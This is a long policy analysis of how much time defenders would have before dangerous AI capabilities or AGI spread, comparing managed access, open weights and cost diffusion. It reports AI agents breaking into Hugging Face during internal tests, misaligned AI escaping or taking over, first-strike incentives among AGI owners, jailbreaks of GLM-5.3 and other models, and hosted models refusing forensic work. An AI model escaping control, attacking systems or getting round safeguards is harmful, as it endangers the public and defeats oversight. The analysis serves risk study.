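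### What managed access costs, and who gets it

Supporters of managed access admit that it has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon say that it slows the spread of benefits, including innovations that could save lives, and makes it harder to check what developers claim about their models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* separates access for defenders from access for independent evaluators. Giving evaluators early access too would help them check developers' claims, but it would not speed up the spread of benefits.

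Delay also costs developers money. Willison (2026) quotes a warning that companies recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a six-week delay uses up almost a quarter of it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic accepted a delay of this length in November. The delay was meant to improve the model's safeguards, so outside defenders gain from it only if they know what to prepare for.

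Deciding who counts as a defender is harder. Glasswing's launch partners included 12 major technology firms, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt observe that federal agencies and infrastructure operators seemed less involved. Governments may restrict access further. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a report that the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos. In a paper for Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees argue that a single developer can't know every system that needs protection, and that letting private companies choose who gets access gives the selected firms a commercial advantage. They want public rules on who is eligible and what participants must do in return. Comcast runs communications networks and would have an interest in such rules, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

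Defenders in other countries have even less say. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that another state's export decision can cut them off while their adversaries use frontier AI. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, finds that Glasswing helped its participants but made software security unequal between firms in different countries. OpenAI has since widened its own programme, and its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, Ukraine and several European cyber agencies among the users. Even defenders who get access can find the terms too strict. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports complaints that limits on the defenders' tier leave researchers worse off than attackers, who use open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) with the safeguards removed.

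The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the more basic objection that restricting models may draw money and political attention away from repairing infrastructure, which would defeat the purpose of a buffer. Commey usefully suggests that anyone who claims a restriction gives defenders time should name the actors it delays, list their other ways to get the capability, and state what protection defenders will deploy and when.

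### Fast progress and an AI with its own aims

Toner does not claim adaptation will be enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil, she is pessimistic about our chances. Even a single threat could be too much if operators find their systems very hard to change. A buffer can also disappear without warning if someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She still thinks using the time well is a better priority than restricting access.

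She also says that her argument does not apply to AI takeover. People have long experience of new tools that make criminals and terrorists more dangerous, but they have no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

Some of the preparation would still help against a malicious AGI with its own aims. Once a software flaw is fixed, neither an escaped AI nor a human hacker can exploit it, and DNA screening could catch a dangerous order from either. If the escaped system is an older model or has few chips, defenders with newer models and more computing power could treat it much like any other strong attacker.

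The timing is much less favourable if the dangerous system is the newest one. A buffer against misuse exists because hostile users get a capability later than its developer does. A misaligned AI has the capability from the start, and may escape before the public has heard of the system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's internal tests. In such a case, $T_{\text{wide}}$ is the wrong date to plan around. Defenders would have only the time that an early forecast gave them, and they wouldn't have a better model to defend with.

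Managed access could even add to the danger. If a grid operator lets a model inspect and repair its control systems, and the model is misaligned, the model has access that it would otherwise have to gain by hacking. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that policymakers should view Mythos in terms of loss of control as well as misuse. OpenAI has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to GPT-6 Cyber, which may reduce this risk, but the monitoring has to work against a model that is very good at breaking into systems.

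Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual kind of loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI. Regulators could forbid this in important roles until the systems are shown to be trustworthy, humans could review the decisions, and governments could remove AI systems that decide badly. The last step works only if people still have the power to remove the systems. After a successful takeover they would have lost that power, so there would be no second round of the cycle in which to learn from the mistake.

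Most protection against such an AI therefore has to come from measures at the frontier, before the system has broad access to anything. Toner thinks chip export controls are more realistic for this, and sees promise in using chips to verify agreements between the United States and China. Anthropic's delay in November also limited its own employees' use of the new model, and the company plans to try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train the next one.

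## The case that the window will be too short or will not help

Adaptation takes at least months, and the defences then have to hold. Some pessimists think the window could close within weeks of the first AGI. Others think even a friendly AGI with a long head start might fail to protect the world, in which case a longer window would do little good.

### What a window of weeks requires

Bergal's scenario of many unsafe builders assumes that safe AGI is harder to build, that software matters more than compute and that secrets leak. It also assumes that individuals' computing power grows quickly and that unsafe AGI is a fairly direct extension of existing techniques. She was extrapolating from the machine learning of 2020, when small teams could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources than large organisations. She doesn't estimate how long the window would last, but her conditions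 take effect at very different speeds.

A follower can close the window within weeks only if secrets leak almost at once, because nobody rebuilds a frontier system from scratch that quickly. A leak gives the follower most of what it lacks if software is the bottleneck. The follower must also have enough hardware already, because stolen code is of little use if compute is the bottleneck.

Growth in compute is too slow to matter over a few weeks. Suppose a group's computing power doubles every year while better algorithms cut the compute it needs to a third. Its position improves sixfold in a year but only by about 15 percent in four weeks. A group that has a tenth of the compute it needs would catch up in about 15 months:

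$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 6} \approx 1.29 \text{ years}$$

The difficulty of building safe AGI could mean that there is no window at all, even though it doesn't make anyone's AGI arrive sooner. A developer who skips a year of safety work may reach AGI before a careful one does, and the first AGI could then be malicious.

Commenters on Bergal's post disagreed about whether large numbers of builders would ever matter. One thought that somebody among the first few would build AGI, and that things would then get much better or much worse before anyone else had a chance. Another guessed that only about one in a hundred of those able to build an unaligned AGI would do so, because laws or a general awareness of the danger would deter the rest. On that guess, the probability of at least one unaligned AGI is just under 10 percent with ten capable builders and 63 percent with a hundred. A third commenter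 doubted the guess after talking to two people who wanted to build AGI, one of whom claimed to be ready to "walk over bodies" for it. Two people are too few to show how common this attitude is, but one such builder would be enough to produce an unaligned AGI.

### A new kind of AI on ten chips

Steve Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AGI, describes a world in which a window of weeks would be quite likely. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that language models will never become AGI by his definition, and that someone will eventually find a simpler and far more powerful learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex. He guesses that it would need a thousandth of the training compute of the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so the new system would take about $2 \times 10^{22}$. With ten H100 chips that each sustain $10^{15}$ operations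 per second, the training would last

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{22}}{10 \times 10^{15}} = 2 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 23 \text{ days}.$$

The treaty drafted at MIRI would require approval for such a run, but ten chips are below its limit for unmonitored hardware, so inspectors could easily miss the run. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups would be able to train such a system once they knew how. The length of the window would then depend almost entirely on how long the first group kept its method secret. A group that was far ahead and very good at secrecy could slow down to test its system, but he thinks this would gain it months at best.

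He also expects very little warning. He thinks that once the new approach does anything impressive, it might need no more than 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. That could take two years, or a single training run could produce the first impressive results and superintelligence in the same week.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues for a slower transition. Developers would first have a weaker and less efficient version of the new algorithm, which they could combine with language models and run on huge clusters. He expects such a cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Based on the board game Go, he estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If he is right, small groups would be at least a year behind, although a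 rival company with its own cluster could follow sooner. Byrnes replies to such arguments that he can't see what bottleneck would let the new AI do impressive work but keep it short of superintelligence for long.

Nobody has found the algorithm, and Byrnes thinks it is "probably 5 to 25 years" away. He compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a large prize, but which might still have a short proof. If the proof announced in November is correct, a language model has helped to prove the hypothesis. That would be evidence against his expectation that these models will remain ordinary research tools, but not against the existence of a simpler algorithm.

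### Why a friendly AGI might fail

A head start may not help even without a new algorithm. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would in many situations fail to stop a bad one. Attack is often easier than defence, people may not trust a friendly AGI enough to give it the power it needs, and the attacker can ignore laws and norms that bind the defenders.

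Byrnes's argument about attack focuses on the near future, before anyone has secured society's networks, and on the danger that an AGI sets off a nuclear war. He thinks an AGI could rebuild what it needed after very little preparation, especially if the world already had enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AGIs. He therefore disagrees with the common reply that an AI would be killing itself if it killed the people who run its power stations and chip factories.

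Attack is not easier than defence in every field. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites an analysis of cybersecurity by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when total investment is low and defenders when it is high. Only the organisations that invest get this defensive advantage. Biology may be worse for defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Attackers can choose the field, so they could still spread disease even if an AGI had made the world's software secure.

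*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use the term "offense-defense balance" for several things, including an attack's cost, damage and difficulty. A cheap attack may do little damage. With an AGI trying to take over, the worrying case is a cheap attack from which people can't recover.

The argument about trust is weak against using an AGI to repair software and much stronger against using one to hunt a hostile AGI across other people's computers. In 2026 companies let Claude Mythos Preview search their own code for flaws. Few governments would let an AGI control nuclear weapons or break into foreign data centres, and they would have good reason to refuse, because the system might be misaligned.

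The same is true of laws. A defender can install a software patch without breaking any, and defenders who obey the law can also buy chips openly, call the police and ask other companies for help. Laws become a serious obstacle if defence requires what AI safety researchers call a pivotal act, a drastic step such as sabotaging every other AGI project. A government could authorise one, but a country it targeted might treat it as an act of war.

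Defence is also harder if the malicious AGI is smarter than the friendly one. Paul Christiano has suggested that aligned AIs could use up the "free energy" before an unaligned one arrives. Free energy here means the opportunities an AI could use to gain power, such as badly protected chips, untapped sources of profit and people who are easy to manipulate. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes objects that the amount of free energy depends on how capable the AI looking for it is. AGIs of ordinary human ability might spend five years securing everything they could, and a superintelligence would still find opportunities they had missed. This is a good objection to relying on an old model against a much better new one. It has little force if the malicious AGI is a stolen copy of the friendly one, because the friendly one could have found the same opportunities months earlier.

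Byrnes therefore thinks only drastic remedies would be adequate, such as preventing anyone from building AGI, or building a friendly AGI that does what it thinks best instead of following instructions. The second would mean giving an AI control to prevent another from taking it.

### When one success is enough

Suppose that defenders run a million copies of a friendly AGI, and an attacker runs a thousand copies of an equally capable one. If they compete for something they can divide, such as income or influence, and each copy does equally well, the attacker gets about 0.1 percent of it, which society could tolerate.

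Numbers help much less if the attacker needs only one success, such as releasing a disease that spreads by itself. If defenders have 100,000 laboratories, power stations and other sites to protect, they can put ten copies at each, while the attacker can send all thousand against one. Or each attacking copy can try a different site. If the defences stop 99.9 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of the thousand succeeds is still

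$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

To get this chance down to 1 percent, a single defence could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. Several weaker defences can do the same job if an attack has to get past all of them. *Defense in Depth* (2019) gives the failure rate that each of $n$ independent layers can have when there are $N$ attempts and the defender accepts an overall risk $L$:

$$p = \left[1 - (1-L)^{1/N}\right]^{1/n}$$

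With a thousand attempts, a 1 percent risk and five layers, $p$ is about 0.1. Each layer can miss one attack in ten.

The example is more hopeful than it first looks, because defenders with a thousandfold advantage in AI labour should be able to build five mediocre layers. The hard part is making the layers independent. If the same AGI designs all five, they may have the same weakness, and an attacker who finds it gets past all of them at once. A commenter on Bergal's post also expects AGIs trained by the same method to cooperate even without being told that the others exist. A misaligned attacker might then find allies among the million defenders. Others in the discussion doubted this because two copies of a system can have opposed goals, as they do when developers train an AI by having it play against itself.

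Adding more defensive AI can also give an attacker more to undermine. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models the ratio between what one more unit of AI does for the attacker and what one more unit does for the defender. Part of the attacker's gain comes from making existing defences less effective, and it adds

$$\frac{|\delta'(a)|\, d}{\delta(a)}$$

to the ratio. Here $d$ is the amount of defensive AI and $\delta(a)$ is how effective it is when the attacker has $a$ units of AI. If one more attacking unit makes all defensive AI 1 percent less effective, this term is 0.1 for a defender with 10 units and 1 for a defender with 100. At that point the next unit helps the attacker more than the defender. The defender with 100 units may still be much safer overall, because the ratio describes only the next unit.

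Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is more optimistic about turning superior resources into physical protection. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) addresses a scenario that ends with an AI takeover. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can surely fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. This is a fair objection to any scenario in which only the attacker can build quickly. But the defenders have to finish before the attack, and millions of building owners have to let them in.

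### Whether it pays to strike first

Even AGIs that obey their owners could cause a disaster. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) expects developers to build AGIs that follow orders, because this is probably easier than giving them good values and because people in charge like power. Unless someone prevents it, more and more people will own a self-improving AGI. One owner could order their AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories, make itself smarter and attack once it could win. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played once by a growing number of players, in which the first to attack probably wins.

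The incentive can be written as a simple inequality. On a scale where ruling the world is worth 1 to an owner and defeat is worth 0, let peace be worth $v$. A first strike succeeds with probability $q$, and if the owner waits, someone else strikes successfully with probability $r$. Striking pays if

$$q > (1-r)\,v.$$

If peace is worth 0.8 and $r$ is 10 percent, an owner gains from striking only when the chance of success is above 72 percent. If $r$ rises to 50 percent, a 40 percent chance is enough. Owners who value peace and trust each other can do better by waiting, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking would be the best choice whatever the others did. Sharing the wealth from AGI would raise $v$, and a credible threat of retaliation would lower $q$. Herd accepts that sharing might keep the peace among a few owners, but he worries about the most ruthless one, who cares least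 about peace and so has the most reason to strike.

The more owners AGI has, the sooner an attack is likely. If each owner has a 1 percent chance of attacking in any year, an attack becomes more likely than not after about 14 years with five owners, and after about eight months with a hundred. This fits Herd's conclusion that the world could survive a handful of AGIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely.

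The step about hiding looks weaker. Factories need land, machinery and electricity, and an AGI that has to hide them will probably grow more slowly than rivals who can build openly. Herd suggests building underground or far from Earth, which would take even longer. Quicker attacks, such as faking messages to provoke a nuclear war, don't need secret factories, but they might leave the attacker with little to rule.

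One commenter objected that if the first attacker can defeat everyone else, a responsible developer who gets AGI first could use the same advantage to stop others from building it. Herd answered that such an act could succeed and still be bloody, so decent people might delay it until someone worse acted. But two days after publishing the essay, he revised it to say that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before self-improving AGI spread, even at considerable risk. He hoped they would declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits.

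He argued along the same lines in later writing. In *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, from March 2025, he predicted that governments would probably pursue AGI and try to keep others from getting it, but left open whether they would act in time. That July, in a comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, he concluded that nonproliferation or a benevolent takeover is probably the only strategy that can last. So Herd sees the window mainly as a chance to prevent a second AGI rather than to prepare to live with one. Another commenter on the 2024 essay doubted that anyone would use the window this way, because AI companies generally obey the law and show no sign of planning a pivotal act, and because the United States did not stop the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb.

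### Early detection and weak first attacks

Defenders may not need perfect protection if they can find a malicious AGI while it is still small. If it has a thousandth as many copies as the defenders, it needs about ten doublings to match them, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. That gives the defenders about ten weeks to find it if its copies double weekly, or about ten days if they double daily, assuming the defenders add no copies of their own.

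Defenders also have to identify what they have found. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. A government that mistook a rogue AI for a foreign military operation might retaliate against the wrong target.

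Stopping an AI that has already spread around the world would be harder. Vermeer, also at RAND, examines three methods that the United States could in theory use alone and at short notice: an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that attack the rogue system. The first two would also cut off hospitals, banks and many of the defenders' own computers. The third should do less damage, but the tools would have to beat a system that may be more capable than they are.

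The first hostile AGIs might be too weak to win, and their failed attacks would warn everyone else. A commenter on Bergal's post doubted this, arguing that an AGI clever enough to do serious damage would also be clever enough to wait. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it in a few months might attack despite poor odds, and a human attacker can be just as impatient. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't wait until they were strong enough to escape all consequences, but they weren't trying to take over the world, so their behaviour is only weak evidence about an AI that is.

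Such warnings are much less likely with the sort of AI that Byrnes expects. It would look unimpressive until shortly before it became superintelligent, and its developers might still be testing it then, so there may never be a weaker version in circulation for anyone to catch.

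## The case that open release helps defenders

Advocates of open release care more about who uses AI during the defence window than about how long the window lasts. They expect wide release to make society safer if defenders adopt a new model faster than attackers do. So far they have argued this mainly about cybersecurity.

### Who adopts AI faster

Joshua Saxe founded the team at Meta that tests models for hacking ability, and recently left to co-found a security company, according to ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he starts from the fact that attackers and defenders can use the same model to look for the same flaws. Defenders outnumber attackers and own far more chips. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it before they release it. They have more reason to hurry, because they are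 already losing. Skilled attackers can break into any organisation they like without AI, so they gain less from a new model.

A simple model shows when these advantages count. Suppose defenders find a given flaw at an average rate of $\lambda_d$ per month and attackers at $\lambda_a$, both at random, and that defenders then need $\tau$ months to install a repair. The chance that the repair is in place before attackers find the flaw is

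$$P = \frac{\lambda_d}{\lambda_d + \lambda_a}\, e^{-\lambda_a \tau}.$$

Suppose defenders take one month on average to find a flaw and attackers take ten. A company that installs repairs within a month fixes 82 percent of flaws before attackers find them, but a hospital that needs a year fixes only 27 percent in time. If a new model doubles the attackers' speed and defenders don't have it, these figures fall to 68 and 8 percent. If defenders also have the model and work twice as fast, the company's figure recovers to 74 percent, but the hospital's stays at about 8.

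This supports Saxe's important point that once attackers have a model, keeping it from defenders only does harm. But both defenders are worse off than before the model existed, even though they search ten times as fast as the attackers throughout. His argument fits new software better, because a company that searches its code for two months before release would find 86 percent of the flaws before any attacker could look for them, and 98 percent with the faster model.

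Saxe argues that defenders can keep up, since AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for a few years without transforming what attackers do. He wrote this in July, before the serious vulnerability disclosures of October. His point about skilled attackers also leaves out less skilled ones. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he expects modified open-weight models to run long scams with very little human supervision.

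He wants developers to offer their best cyber capabilities widely through closed models, monitor how they are used and respond quickly to abuse. He thinks attackers will avoid a service where a dedicated team watches them, and they already have open-weight models only a few months behind the closed ones. Defenders should use the closed models to fix basic problems they have neglected, such as exposed administration pages, missing two-step logins and software with known flaws.

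Saxe also wants American companies to publish the weights of stronger models, but for a different reason. He fears that most AI in democracies could run on models China indirectly controls, and that those models could carry out commands on everyone's servers. He accepts that American open-weight models would help attackers, but judges the Chinese risk to be much larger. So his argument about faster defenders mainly supports wide access to closed models, while his case for publishing weights depends on how dangerous Chinese models are. He feared that American companies might abandon open weights, but they have not. In December, Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, who follow open models for the newsletter Interconnects, discussed Amazon's new open model, Ergo, in *Podcast #21* (2026).

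### Methods, weights and monitored access

People debating openness often conflate three things that affect the window differently: publishing the methods for building a model, publishing its weights, and giving many people access to a closed model that the developer monitors.

Publishing methods lets others rebuild the system sooner. In the earlier example, rebuilding takes 24 months, release of the weights comes after 8 months and theft after 14. If published methods cut rebuilding to 12 months, the window is still 8 months. It would shrink, from 14 months to 12, only if nobody released the weights. A group without a large data centre gains little at first, because it still lacks the compute for training. Meanwhile, outside researchers can study the methods and forecast what they will make possible.

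If a developer publishes an AGI's weights on the day training ends, anyone with the hardware can run it immediately, so defenders get no head start. Defenders can modify the model and keep it on their own machines, but so can everyone else. In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. An open-source AGI would therefore be easier to rebuild than an open-weight one.

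Monitored access lets defenders use the strongest model early without changing the date of its release or theft. Hostile users may still try to misuse the service, and customers could speed up rebuilding by distilling the model. Defenders also keep their access only for as long as the developer and its government allow. On 12 June 2026, after Amazon had warned officials of a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable, the White House put Fable and Mythos under export controls that covered all foreign nationals. The Stimson Center reports that Anthropic had to withdraw both products entirely because complying was so complicated.

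Some developers now offer monitored access first and publish the weights later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai held back the model's weights for safety testing because it had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Lambert and Brand (2026) report in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* that in October Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own service for about two weeks before the date it had promised to release the weights. Two weeks is long enough to test a model against important software, but a hospital that installs software fixes once a year would need much longer to prepare.

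### The open letter

On 24 July 2026, while the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, a group of technology companies led by NVIDIA and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). About two dozen organisations signed at first, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. The signatories include Meta, Amazon, Hugging Face and the security firm CrowdStrike, as well as Google and OpenAI, which keep their own best models closed. Anthropic is not on the list. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits.

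Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open models would let businesses choose a cheap model for a simple job, avoid depending on one supplier and keep control of their data. Their first main safety argument is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. Their second is that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them makes each a single point of failure. The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos the month before is a good example of the risk of relying on a few models, though it was caused by a government order and not a technical fault.

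The signatories also compare open weights to open-source software, where many people examine the code and fix the flaws they find. The comparison only partly works. Anyone can read source code and propose a repair, and most users then install the update. Researchers can test how a downloaded model behaves, but they can't read its weights the way they read code, and a criminal with an old copy has no reason to accept a safer version. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes the same point against open release.

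Companies on both sides of the debate have money at stake. Artzi observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that NVIDIA benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with cheaper open ones. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, and Artzi takes several of the arguments for openness seriously, including that it could make power less concentrated.

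### The investigation at Hugging Face

Advocates of open release can point to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which left the defenders with a log of more than 17,000 events to understand. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent the material to leading commercial models. The material contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

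Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The investigators used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the stolen credentials in the log did not have to leave the company's systems. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containment and forensic work with open-source models when OpenAI's team made contact.

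This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model nobody else can switch off, but weaker evidence for publishing the weights of every frontier model. GLM-5.2 helped investigate an intrusion that had already happened. Giving investigators special access to hosted models could have solved the problem of refusals, but they would still have had to send secrets to an outside company. Hugging Face says the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

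Many defenders could not easily follow this advice. Under the disclosure, one reader asked whether an organisation without an expensive eight-chip server could do anything similar, and another replied that four of NVIDIA's small Spark machines would be enough. If that is right, a modest criminal group could afford the same equipment. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, thinks the long-term benefit of open models as cheap, plentiful intelligence is still very far off because computing power is so scarce. In Saxe's argument, defenders own more chips in total than attackers, but an individual defender such as a rural hospital may still have none.

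### Safeguards that users can remove

The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could be misused, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports these results, along with an argument from Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

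Delangue is right that defenders can reuse a good defence, but each organisation still has to install it. In the model above, the hospital that takes a year to install it gains almost nothing from better tools for finding flaws. Papadatos's objection is therefore strongest for organisations with old systems and few staff. Large software companies can change about as quickly as a criminal gang, at least in the products they host themselves.

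Safeguards on closed models fail too. Researchers at Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can repair their models for every user at once, whereas the user of a downloaded model can remove its safeguards and the developer can't restore them.

At Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, got past the newer GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, adds that the researchers could also alter the model so that it refused less and still did most normal tasks. On a test of writing working attacks against a browser component, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos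 Preview in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can also benefit from the model.

Some companies publish tools to make open models safer. Mistral's Shieldstral screens text and images against written rules, and Cisco's Antares models look for flaws in code. A business can put Shieldstral in front of its own chatbot, but an attacker will leave it out. Antares is more useful against attackers because it helps defenders whichever model the attacker uses.

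Released weights cannot be recalled, which matters most when people later discover a new use for a model. Zvi Mowshowitz raised this concern in *AI #197* in December, when US agencies and large technology companies were urging a rapid move to new encryption. He expects AI to gain abilities nobody considered in advance, and thinks some would be far more frightening if closed American models did not have a large lead.

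Saxe answers that restriction won't work anyway, because it would need more cooperation between the United States and China than the two have managed on other disputes. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees that it is too late to keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious users. Their argument is strong for abilities that open-weight models already have, but it doesn't show that a developer should publish the next model, because even a delay of a few months gives some defenders time to act.

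### What Lambert changed his mind about

Lambert's newsletter is among the signatories of the open letter, and he has publicly revised part of his case. In April, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called it a "total blessing" that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed ones can do, because he thought the delay gave people time to watch the frontier and still left room for useful open models. GLM-5.3 came out in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

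In early October he went further, writing in Interconnects that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He thought there would have been more hacking, but no sudden jump in danger. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after the October wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by his earlier piece, but says he is nervous about it and is no expert in cybersecurity. He regrets the word "fine", which he had not defined. He now expects the whole industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software, and gives more credit to the safety researchers who predicted a period of instability. He still thinks some warnings of disaster were exaggerated and that people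 are good at muddling through.

He also maintains that finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in the Firefox browser. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. The argument is fair for the Firefox flaw, but it is weaker where a flaw lets an attacker take over a server directly.

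October's events are a poor test of open weights. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that researchers found the most serious flaws, which were in the web language PHP, with OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol. The events are therefore stronger evidence against the belief that AI hacking would change little than against publishing weights. Lambert's original evidence was also thin, since a month is a short time for attackers to learn a new tool and for victims to discover and report attacks.

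### From hacking tools to AGI

The argument for open release would have to be extended a long way to cover AGI. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that is neutral on whether governments should allow open weights, suggests how it could be. Closed models have been about six months ahead of open ones for several years. If the closed AIs are aligned and the open ones are dangerous, the closed AIs would have six months to warn people and prepare, and defence would still have the advantage afterwards. But this protection depends on the closed developers' lead, and defenders would lose those six months if the leading developer published its own AGI immediately.

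The other difficulty is that an AGI could attack people through more than their software. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with a strong presumption in favour of open source, partly because researchers need open models to study how AI works inside. But it expects attack to outpace defence in the long run, as AI speeds up science and leads to new weapons of mass destruction. Human bodies will stay roughly as vulnerable as they are now, even if companies can repair their servers. Saxe's defenders can check a program before they release it, but they can't check a new disease before an attacker releases it.

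## How fast a fixed capability becomes cheap

A small group can't afford to train a model like today's best. Unless somebody publishes or steals one, the group has to wait for the price of training to fall, which can happen very quickly. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars by 2021. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown give this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, where they analyse how falling prices affect the spread of dangerous capabilities.

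### More builders and better models

Training gets cheaper because chips do more computation per dollar, and because better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Pilz, Heim and Brown combine the two in one expression:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $i$ is the money a developer spends on training compute, $f_h$ converts that money into a number of operations, and $f_a$ converts the operations into the performance $p$ of the finished model. When either function improves, more developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets a better model from the same budget (the performance effect).

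Suppose a dangerous capability would cost 3 billion dollars to train today, and the cost falls threefold a year. A leader that spends 1 billion dollars on a training run gets the capability after one year. A company that spends 100 million gets it after about three years, and a research group with 1 million after a little over seven. When the company gets the capability, the leader has a better model, because it benefits from the same efficiency gains and can still spend ten times as much on a run.

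This is why the biggest spenders usually discover dangerous capabilities first, though not every capability needs a large budget. AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein shapes, took about $10^{20}$ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took in the same year. A specialised biological model with dangerous uses could therefore come from a small laboratory that nobody is watching. A large developer may also overlook a capability it doesn't test for, and hostile users could then discover it after release.

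The number of developers should grow quickly. Epoch AI projects that by 2030 developers will have trained tens to hundreds of models with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, about five times the training compute of GPT-4.

The leader's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one has little extra value and anyone can match the best. The same could happen with a harmful task. Once a model is good enough to help someone make a known virus, further progress adds little to that danger, but more and more people can afford the model. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that large developers would still be able to run more copies of their models, and run them faster. This could help defend networks, where there is a lot of code to check.

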